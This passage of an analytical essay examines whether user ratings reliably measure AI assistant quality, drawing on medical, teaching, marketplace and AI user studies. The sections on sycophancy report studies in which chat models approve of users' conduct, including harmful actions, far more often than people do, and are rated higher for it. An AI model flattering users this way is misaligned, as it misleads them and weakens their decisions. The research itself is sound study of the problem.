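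Antibiotics for coughs and colds are a useful test of patients' ratings, because viruses cause most of these infections and antibiotics don't work on viruses, so good care often means not prescribing them. *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) studied an online service where patients consult a doctor and give a rating of up to five stars. According to the trade news site HealthExec, 90.9% of patients who got an antibiotic gave five stars, compared with 86% of those who got another medicine and 72.5% of those who got no prescription. *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (CIDRAP, 2019) describes a similar result from more than 12,000 online visits for children, in which doctors who prescribed antibiotics were over three times as likely to get five stars.

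If the prescriptions caused these differences, a doctor who gives antibiotics to 80% of patients and nothing to the rest would get five stars from about 87% of all patients. A more careful doctor who gives antibiotics to 20% and nothing to the rest would get five stars from about 76%. If the careful doctor gave the other 80% a different medicine instead of nothing, the figure would also be about 87%. Patients may have been satisfied largely because they were prescribed something. Ratings alone can't show whether the substitute relieved a cough or was as useless as the antibiotic.

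In Chinese primary care, *Help-seeking and antibiotic prescribing for acute cough* found that patients given antibiotics had 2.8 times the odds of being more satisfied than patients who were not. They also reported recovering in 6.1 days on average, compared with 8.3 for the others. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too imprecise to rule out a real benefit. Because patients were not randomly assigned to receive antibiotics, the higher satisfaction may reflect faster recovery or other differences between the groups.

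Other studies found that antibiotics had little or no effect on satisfaction. In *Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations*, US veterans who got antibiotics scored 67.7 points for satisfaction and those who didn't scored 66.9. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of coughs in several countries, found lower satisfaction without antibiotics only among patients who had hoped for them. According to *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics*, delayed prescriptions, which patients are meant to use only if they don't improve, mostly had no significant effect on satisfaction, although one British study found a drop.

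A small effect can matter when competitors have similar scores. Across 7,800 general practices in England, those that prescribed fewer antibiotics had slightly less satisfied patients. If the link is causal, cutting prescribing by a quarter would lower a practice's satisfaction scores by only 0.5–1.0%, but its national ranking by 3 to 6 percentile points.

Online consultations are probably the closest human parallel to an AI assistant, since the patient consults a stranger briefly and remotely, then gives a star rating. If one version of an assistant refuses more requests than another, its developer should expect lower ratings for it even if every refusal is right. The findings on delayed prescriptions and substitute medicines suggest that the size of this penalty also depends on what the assistant offers instead. To distinguish the penalty from a real difference in quality, the developer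 could have experts identify requests that an assistant should refuse, and analyze ratings of the answers to those requests separately.

### Teaching that demands effort

In 1981 the education researcher Peter Cohen pooled studies of 68 courses in which several teachers taught separate groups of students. Groups that rated their teacher more highly tended to do better in exams, with an average correlation of 0.43.

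Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) reanalyzed this evidence, added later studies and found no significant correlation. The earlier result came largely from small studies. With ten groups of students, a correlation must reach 0.63 to be statistically significant, so if journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will show strong correlations even when the true correlation is zero. Larger studies found little or no correlation. Still, teachers who share a syllabus may differ too little for students to tell them apart, and in many courses students choose their own group. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't rule out that students can recognize a terrible teacher.

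Carrell and West (2010) had a stronger design. The US Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to teachers in required courses, gives everyone in a course the same exam, and then requires more advanced courses in the same area. Among 10,534 students, introductory calculus teachers whose students did well in the exam also got higher ratings. But those teachers' students tended to do worse in the later courses, so the ratings were a misleading guide to later performance.

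Perhaps the popular teachers drilled students for the exam, while others taught a deeper understanding that only helped later, but Carrell and West couldn't observe this directly. The effects were also small, because a teacher one standard deviation better at raising calculus scores raised them by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and a military academy is an unusual setting for research. However, Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found the same pattern with random assignment at Bocconi University in Milan, where teachers whose students did better in later courses got lower ratings, and ratings also varied with the weather.

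Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of teaching the same material to 149 physics students at Harvard. In one class, students listened as the instructor explained and solved problems. In the other, they first tried the problems in small groups. Each student had one class of each kind on different topics, so harsh and generous raters affected both methods equally. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test after the class with group work, but their reports of how much they had learned were 0.56 standard deviations lower. They apparently judged their learning by how easy the class felt, and the lecture felt easier.

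The earlier arithmetic for versions A and B gives a rough estimate of this bias. If students' reports otherwise tracked learning at a correlation of 0.4, the active class's reports should have been 0.18 standard deviations higher (0.4 × 0.46). They were 0.56 lower, which implies a bias of about 0.74, five times the 0.15 assumed for flattery. The students were used to lectures, and the experiment covered only two class meetings and tested them immediately. With more practice, they might have come to recognize the benefits of the harder class.

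These results apply most directly to assistants that people use for learning. A version that gives hints and asks the student to try again will probably get lower ratings than one that supplies the solution, even if its users do better in a later exam. But many users want a finished cover letter or a working spreadsheet. For them, saving effort is a benefit, and they may be right to give a higher rating to the version that does the work.

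### When ratings affect someone's income

Raters become less candid when a low score can hurt someone. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) studied an online marketplace where employers hire and rate freelancers. The average rating rose by about one star over roughly a decade, and neither better work nor a different mix of freelancers could fully explain the increase. Employers knew that a bad public rating could keep a freelancer from getting future jobs, so they hesitated to give one. As high ratings became normal, lower ones did more harm, and employers grew even more reluctant to give them. When the marketplace also asked for private feedback, employers were much more candid, and their answers better predicted freelancers' later performance.

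Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback. Buyers who had a bad experience often left no rating. The researchers therefore calculated positive ratings as a share of all sales, so a missing rating counted against the seller. This share was better than the feedback percentage at predicting whether buyers would return to eBay.

Thumbs ratings of an assistant should suffer less from this kind of inflation, because they are private and nobody loses work over them. Inflation that affects two versions equally would also cancel out in an A/B test. Users who leave no rating are more of a concern. To account for them, a developer could copy the eBay measure and count thumbs-ups as a share of all answers, though a chattier version might also prompt more people to press the button.

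Providers change their behavior too. Fenton and colleagues cite research showing that doctors whose pay depends more on patient satisfaction are more likely to order services that often bring little benefit, such as advanced scans for new back pain. Doctors may give in to patients even without a bonus. In a British survey, 45% of general practitioners admitted prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection while knowing they wouldn't work.

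Training an assistant on user ratings creates a similar incentive. A doctor whose bonus depends on satisfaction can still lose a medical license for reckless prescribing, but a developer that trains mainly on ratings has to add its own penalty for mistakes users can't see.

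## Experiments comparing users' reports with measured performance

Some experiments have studied users of AI directly, rather than patients or students rating other people. In the most useful ones, researchers randomly assigned people to different tools, measured how well each person performed, and asked what they thought of the tool. The results can show whether the tool that got better reports from users also helped them more.

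### Whether AI saves programmers time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI tools for that task. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

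The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and at the end of the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%.

Yet the same programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They were wrong, though, about which way of working was faster. The arithmetic for versions A and B gave the same pattern. The programmers' error looks like bias rather than noise, since on average it favored AI.

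The measured times were self-reports too, because the programmers logged their own minutes for each task. But a programmer can log minutes by looking at a clock, whereas estimating how much time AI saved requires imagining the same task without it. A company could therefore ask users how long a task took, rather than how much time they saved, and estimate the savings by randomly assigning whether AI is used and comparing the reported times.

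Screen recordings suggest one reason the programmers felt faster. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort. The programmers may have judged speed by effort, much as the Harvard physics students judged their learning by how easy the class felt, but the trial didn't test this. Outside experts were even further off, with economists forecasting that AI would cut the time by 39% and machine-learning researchers forecasting 38%.

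The first trial's finding of a slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR believes the true savings are larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were often missing from the experiment. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Participants who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took. METR concludes that AI was probably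 speeding up programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data too unreliable to show by how much.

Programmers who say AI makes them faster are therefore probably correct today, but their estimates may still be too high. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. That would mean taking 67% less time, whereas the second trial found reductions of 18% and 4%. The actual saving may be between these figures, since the trial probably missed the largest savings and only about 2% of the people METR emailed for the survey responded.

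When METR asked how much AI increased the value of people's work instead of its speed, the median answers were much lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. One likely reason is that people use AI for extra, less important tasks that it does quickly, such as building a dashboard for a research project. Answers to the different value questions were moderately consistent, but people who overestimate AI's benefits can also answer consistently.

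METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the first trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected.

These trials compare AI with no AI, so they can't show whether the bias differs between two assistants. If it does, users could rate an assistant that feels easier to use above one that saves them at least as much time.

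### Programmers' ratings of different models

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several assistants. The participants were 243 people, mostly computer science students, who had 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks. Some worked without AI, and each of the others had one model, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. Software timed the work and tested the code. At the end, participants rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

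People without AI took about 400 seconds per task. The table shows how three models changed that time, with the autocomplete and chat versions of each model combined. CodeLlama is a family of open models from Meta, and the 34b version is the larger one.

| Model | Change in time per task | Average helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 4.19 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 3.3 |
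| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 5.09 |

Users gave the highest rating to GPT-3.5, which also saved the most time, but they rated the smaller CodeLlama model above the larger one. Among people using chat, those with the larger CodeLlama model finished tasks 22.8% faster than those with the smaller one, with an uncertainty range of 2.8% to 38.7%.

Participants' comments suggest why they disliked the larger model. In chat it took about ten seconds to answer, twice as long as the others. As an autocomplete tool, it often made suggestions that were unrelated to the surrounding code or in the wrong programming language. Users had good reason to rate it lower for these faults, but a company that relied on their ratings to save programmers' time would have chosen the wrong CodeLlama model.

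This looks like a bias that differs between systems, although noise could also explain it. Roughly 60 people used each model. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of the difference would be nearly half a point, and the gap of 0.89 is about twice that. The time savings were also uncertain, since only the saving from GPT-3.5 was statistically significant compared with no AI. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

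Participants also rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with either. That preference would mislead a company choosing between the two interfaces, but not one comparing two chat models, because it would raise both models' ratings equally.

The rate at which users accepted suggestions, a behavioural signal, had the same problem as the ratings. Users accepted 5% of the larger CodeLlama model's autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% for the smaller one and 15% for GPT-3.5. But when Mozannar and colleagues checked the code again up to a minute later, accepted suggestions from the larger CodeLlama model were more likely to still be there than those from the smaller one. With only three models this is weak evidence, but how often users keep accepted suggestions may be a better measure of usefulness than how often they accept them.

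### Expectations and politeness

People may rate a model higher just because they have heard it is a company's best. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* by misleading people about which model they were using. They gave each of 162 online workers in the United States one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4.

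Each participant first saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw an accurate page, a third saw a page for a stronger model from the same company, and a third saw a page for a weaker one. A person using GPT-3.5 might therefore believe they were using GPT-5.

Participants then worked with the chatbot on three tasks, always in the same order. They tried to recreate a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny acronyms. The best entry in each task earned $10. Before and after the session, participants rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale and its intelligence on a seven-point scale.

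Before the tasks, people who had seen an overstated page rated the model's intelligence at 5.46, and people who had seen an understated page rated it at 4.79. The gap was 0.66 standard deviations. On usefulness and ease of use, it was 0.43. Working with the model led the first group to lower their ratings and the second to raise theirs, but the gap did not close completely. (The description of the procedure puts the first questionnaire before the landing page. This must be a slip if the page caused the initial gap.)

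The landing page had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, but the actual model did. Upgrading the model by one level, for example from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing the page from understated to accurate, or from accurate to overstated, was associated with an increase of 0.14 standard deviations. The uncertainty range, calculated from the reported p-value, is about −0.11 to 0.38, so the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

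Morabito and colleagues then looked for what predicted a change in each person's impression of the model. They report standardized coefficients (β), which equal ordinary correlations here because there was only one predictor.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
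| Gain in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |

They conclude that users' ratings measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model. The table can't support that, because a change in impression is not a rating. Suppose two people produce equally good work with the same model and both rate it 4, but one had expected a 3 and the other a 5. Their ratings match the equal quality of their work, even though one person's impression rose by a point and the other's fell by a point. Impressions also unsurprisingly rose when a model beat expectations, because the two questions are so similar.

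The quality scores were also noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated at only 0.30 with the average grades of three human raters, and at 0.16 for the acronyms. The human raters' grades also correlated with one another at 0.30, but an average of three raters' grades is less noisy than one rater's, so a fourth human rater of the same quality should have correlated with that average at about 0.41.

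Based on these figures, GPT-5's grades would correlate at about 0.4 with quality as human raters see it. A true correlation of 0.27 between quality and the change in impressions would then appear in the data as 0.11. Averaging the three tasks removes some of the noise in the grades, but the near-zero correlations are still weaker evidence than they seem.

The effect of the landing page is more convincing because participants were assigned to pages at random. This bias differs between systems whenever users believe they know which model they have. Even if using the system removed three quarters of the initial gap, the remaining 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations would be about as large as the bias assumed for version B, which was enough to make the worse version win. The bias should cancel in an A/B test where users don't know their version, but it would not if a company compared ratings from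 before and after a heavily advertised launch.

The pages also changed how people worked in the acronym task. Participants with overstated pages sent more and shorter messages than those with understated pages, and their entries were about twice as close to the model's wording. A company that treats extra messages as a sign of approval could misread this, because these users seem to have been repeating requests the model wasn't fulfilling.

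Ratings can also depend on whether people give them on the computer they are rating. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had 30 people do a task with a text-based computer and then answer questions about its performance. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher and more uniform ratings than those who answered on an identical computer or on paper, as people do when the person asking for a rating is the one being rated. A second experiment, with 30 people and talking computers, had the same result.

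These were small experiments with the computers of the 1990s, and today's users may be more or less polite to a chatbot. If every version of an assistant asks for ratings the same way, politeness should raise all their scores by a similar amount, but if it also makes ratings more uniform, good and bad answers will be harder to tell apart. Comparisons between versions become unfair if one asks "Did I help?" in the chat while another relies on a button, or if users are more reluctant to criticize a friendlier version. A developer can reduce the problem by collecting ratings outside the conversation.

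### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to name a likely condition and decide what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. The control group used whatever source they would normally use, and the other participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+.

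On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. They did worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing what to do. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and, according to Nature Asia (2026), found that people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

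These results are about decisions, not ratings, so they don't show what kind of error users' ratings contain. They do show a weakness in expert judgement, because a doctor who graded the models' answers to complete case descriptions would have greatly overestimated how much the models help the public. If users' ratings had disagreed with that doctor's, the users' ratings might have been more accurate.

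Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people without medical training answers to health questions, some written by doctors and some by AI. Physicians had already sorted the AI answers by accuracy. Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they would be likely to follow the advice.

This bias differs between sources because something about the AI answers, perhaps their fluency or tone, made up for their errors in participants' judgments. The bias could be smaller in a comparison between two AI models that write in a similar style, since both might benefit equally. Participants were also judging answers to other people's questions, and may have read them less critically than they would read advice about their own health.

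*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before seeing the doctor. The chatbot invited patients to describe their symptoms and gave them personalized guidance.

The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. In line with this advice, access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so the estimated effects on actual users were larger, at 27 and 16 points.

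Whether patients were better off is unclear. Fewer unnecessary antibiotics would be a benefit, but some patients may have missed drugs they needed, and some of the extra tests may have been wasteful. Total spending didn't change. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but this result was only marginally significant. They may also have sought less care.

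Patients probably couldn't have reported these effects themselves, because nobody knows what their doctor would have prescribed if they hadn't used the chatbot. The experiment tested only one chatbot, so it can't show whether a better chatbot would get higher ratings than a worse one.

Patients with access to the chatbot tended to be less satisfied with their visit and to find communication with the doctor less smooth, though these estimates were imprecise. Doctors, however, found these patients easier to communicate with. A company that asked only about the chatbot would have missed a possible harm to the patient's relationship with the doctor.

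### Patient actors and specialists

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations. Trained actors played patients in 100 cases, each with three visits by text chat. They went through each case once with AMIE and once with a primary care doctor, without being told which was which. The actors rated each visit, and specialists separately rated the transcripts and treatment plans.

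The researchers compared the ratings on ten aspects of care, such as shared decision-making and organization of the visit. In the median comparison, AMIE and the doctor tied in 50% of cases, AMIE scored higher in 42%, and the doctor scored higher in 8%. Actors and specialists both tended to favor AMIE.

The actors playing patients and the specialists therefore agreed on which system was better overall. But the two systems were very different, and one was preferred about five times as often as the other. A company usually has to choose between much more similar versions. The agreement also doesn't show that the actors could recognize good medical care. Palepu and colleagues had only the specialists rate how well the systems weighed alternative treatments, knew the illness and predicted its course, and patients' ratings are most likely to be wrong on questions like these.

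In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) compared a version of AMIE, early-career doctors, and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants on 60 cases. Each interviewed patient actors and then drafted a diagnosis for a supervising doctor. They were not supposed to give the patient medical advice.

Actors strongly preferred AMIE on questions such as whether it listened, showed empathy and put them at ease. Independent doctors also rated its diagnoses more highly. An automatic grader marked AMIE's first diagnosis correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

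The actors therefore favored the most accurate system in their ratings, even though they had been told not to expect a diagnosis. Good questioning may explain both the ratings and the accuracy, since it can make a patient feel heard and uncover the facts needed for a diagnosis. AMIE's questions covered 64.2% of the important warning signs, compared with 40.0% for the doctors and 51.7% for the other group.

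Expert judgment was also an imperfect criterion here. When supervising doctors edited AMIE's drafts, independent doctors judged that the edits improved the diagnoses in 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%. A developer who treated the supervisors' edits as correct would have marked some of AMIE's better diagnoses as mistakes.

Neither AMIE experiment found a bias large enough to make the patient actors prefer the worse system. But AMIE was better in both manner and medical quality, so actors who judged only manner would have made the same choice. A stronger test would have them compare a warm version that makes medical mistakes with a blunt version that is medically accurate.

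## Experiments on flattery, advice and later outcomes

Unlike the AMIE trials, some experiments test assistants that please people now but may harm them later, or at least fail to help.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which an assistant approves of users' actions or self-image whether or not they deserve it. An assistant can do this even while contradicting the user, since someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" may hope to hear that they didn't.

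### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had also answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The top comment on each post said that the poster had behaved badly. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having mailed some documents. An AI judge labeled whether each reply approved of what the user had done.

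When replies to the advice requests took a clear side, people approved in 39% of cases and the models in 87% on average. The models also excused the user in 51% of the forum disputes and approved of 47% of the harmful actions. In one dispute, the user had left bags of trash hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. The top comment was that visitors should take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up commendable.

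The paper's headline figure is that AI models approve 49% more often than people. The 49% appears to be the average of three gaps in percentage points, and there were no human answers to compare with for the harmful actions. For ordinary advice, the models approved more than twice as often as people.

These percentages leave out replies that took no clear side, which made up most of the replies to the advice requests. According to the counts in a preprint of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), people openly approved in 12% of all their replies and the models in 11% to 40%, and two of the eleven models no longer approved clearly more often than people. The 51% in the forum result could reflect poor judgement as well as flattery, because the top comment had condemned every user in the sample. A model could therefore only err by being too lenient, and one that answered at random would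 have excused about half of the users.

The tests ran between March and August 2025 on models that developers have since replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the paper by pointing to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

### What approval does to ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that the forum had judged against them. In one dispute, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved, and then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute.

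In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions, assigned at random, to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The model had to be polite and empathetic in both versions. Afterward, participants answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The score for willingness to repair the conflict combined three questions about whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

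The table shows how much higher or lower participants in this third experiment scored with the approving model than with the disapproving one. The last column adjusts for the type of conflict and for traits such as age, personality and attitude to AI.

| Outcome (1–7 scale) | Difference (95% range) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | +0.375 |
| Intention to use the model again | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) | +0.506 |
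| Belief that one was right | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | +1.077 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | −0.530 |

The effects on belief and willingness to repair were larger in the imagined disputes. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one.

The margins of error imply that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the approving model's lead was about a third of a standard deviation, twice the bias of 0.15 assumed for version B. But this experiment compared a model that always approved with one that always condemned, and two releases of one assistant would usually differ much less. The condemning model's lower ratings may also have been partly accurate, since a model that blames the user whatever happened doesn't give good advice.

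The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people surer of themselves and how much came from criticism making them less sure.

Participants didn't seem to notice the bias. When they described their impressions, 7% of those who had used the approving model called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% of those who had used the disapproving model. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, participants rated replies lower when they believed an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much.

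### Whether less apology is a worse outcome

Some people may be better off apologizing less, such as someone who says sorry to a bullying partner after every quarrel. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues looked for ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, so the disapproving model probably pushed some people toward apologies they didn't owe.

The case for harm is stronger in the imagined disputes, where the forum had judged that the person was in the wrong, although it had heard only one side. Repairing a relationship is also often worthwhile even if you were mostly right. One of the three questions asked only about doing something to make things better, which doesn't require admitting guilt.

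The live-chat experiment shows that users' ratings of advice about a conflict depend partly on whose side the assistant takes, whether or not that side is right. The researchers assigned the model's opinion at random, so it contained no information about who was right. It still moved people's belief that they were right by a full point, and they gave higher ratings when it favored them.

To learn which advice did harm, researchers would have to contact both people in each conflict some weeks later. A simpler test would have judges read both sides and decide whether the user owed an apology. A good assistant should make users more willing to apologize when they owe an apology, but not otherwise.

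### Following advice without lasting gains

Much personal advice doesn't involve taking sides, but people may still like and follow it without benefiting. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, with different instructions to the model, and a ninth talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

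In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose conversations also included suggestions. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it. But people don't follow AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized assistants, cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly, which suggests that users can judge the reasons they read even though they can't judge how the advice will turn out.

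Luettgau and colleagues combined several standard questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with an uncertainty range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. A company that checked users' well-being immediately would have preferred the hobby conversations, but it would have found no clear difference a few weeks later.

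At follow-up, participants also answered the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the hobby group, so it may reflect what kind of people follow suggestions, or the benefit of doing almost anything new. A company that surveyed only people who had discussed a problem would have lacked this comparison and might have concluded that its advice worked.

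The delayed question did better at comparing groups. Like the well-being score, it showed no overall difference between advice and hobbies. Both measures were also slightly better for versions of the model that had personal information about the user, although for the delayed question only among people who had followed the advice. This is modest evidence that asking later helps, but the same people supplied both measures, so they could share a bias.

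The UK trial leaves open whether AI advice is useful. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have felt without one. A single conversation might also improve someone's résumé without changing their general well-being. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better after chatbot conversations than after writing in a journal, but it measured how they felt at the time. In the UK trial, well-being had returned to roughly its starting level within weeks.

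Experienced advisers can't easily predict such outcomes from the text alone. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked people such as teachers, counselors and fitness coaches to judge replies to 50 requests for help with self-discipline, without telling them which replies came from AI. The advisers preferred replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the best-rated Reddit comments, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. Their ratings were predictions that may have been right, but nobody in the study followed the advice.

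### When first impressions fade

Users' opinions of an assistant can also change as they keep using it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomized trials in which researchers varied how strongly an assistant encouraged an emotional bond with the user. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding more of the pattern strengthened this behavior, and subtracting it made the assistant more distant.

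People generally found relationship-seeking assistants more appealing than purely functional ones, but more relationship-seeking behaviour did not always increase the appeal. The researchers suggest that dramatic displays of emotion, or claims to have had personal experiences, may put people off. With repeated use, people warmed to the distant assistants, and the relationship-seeking ones lost appeal relative to them.

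A short A/B test could therefore favor a warmer version whose lead would shrink over time. Meta typically checked its chatbot tests after a week, which may be too soon to detect the decline. Asking users again later would reveal it, so repeated self-report can correct the first ratings in this case.

Behavioural signals might not show a fall in how much users like an assistant. The paper compares its findings to dependency, where people keep wanting something that they no longer enjoy or that harms them. If users became attached to an assistant in this way, the number of days they returned could stay high after their liking had fallen.

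### Asking about the person instead of the answer

The results of a mental-health app trial are more favorable to self-report. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions to use Flourish, an app built around an AI well-being coach, or to wait for access. Students with the app had to use it at least twice a week. Both groups answered the same questionnaires four times over six weeks.

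Students with the app did better over time on positive feelings, loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. By week 6, they scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than the other group on positive feelings. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

These questionnaires avoid several problems with rating answers. Students report how lonely or calm they feel, not whether the chatbot was good, so those who enjoy flattery have less reason to give a higher score. The researchers also surveyed students who rarely opened the app, whereas thumbs ratings come only from users who choose to give them. Because the researchers assigned the app at random, generous and harsh raters should be about equally common in both groups. The first questionnaire also provides a baseline for each student, which removes some of the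 noise.

The scores can even reflect effects that no rating of an answer could. For example, if the coach persuades a student to call a friend, the benefit comes from the friend, days after the conversation with the coach.

But the students knew whether they had the app. Those who had it may have expected to feel better or wanted to please the researchers, and those waiting for it may have felt left out. In the blinding trials, most of them of acupuncture, that kind of knowledge made a difference of 0.56 standard deviations, more than the app's whole effect on positive feelings. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They point to students' written comments, 58% of which described better well-being, but politeness and expectations could affect those comments too.

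The students didn't report less anxiety or stress, which they probably would have done if they had only wanted to please the researchers. This is some evidence that the benefit wasn't purely imagined. However, most of the students weren't clinically ill to begin with, so those scores had less room to improve.

The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The six significant trends had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for testing a dozen outcomes. The difference in positive feelings at week 6 was clearer, with a p-value of 0.002. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares.

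The UK trial partly addressed the blinding problem by having everyone talk to a chatbot, and it found no lasting advantage for advice. That doesn't contradict the Flourish result, because six weeks with a specially built app is very different from one conversation with GPT-4o. A trial that gave half the students Flourish and the other half an ordinary chatbot, and described both to them in the same terms, would show more clearly what the app contributed.

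A developer comparing two versions of an assistant is better placed than either team, because users in an A/B test usually don't know which version they have. The developer could send both groups the same short well-being questionnaire before the test and again a month later. Small effects would take many users to detect. By the earlier formula, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations requires about 144 people per version, but an effect of 0.05 requires nearly 6,300. If the first and second scores correlated at 0.7, adjusting for the first would roughly halve these numbers. The developer would also need to check that the two groups were equally likely to answer the second questionnaire.

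### Rating an answer after the consequences

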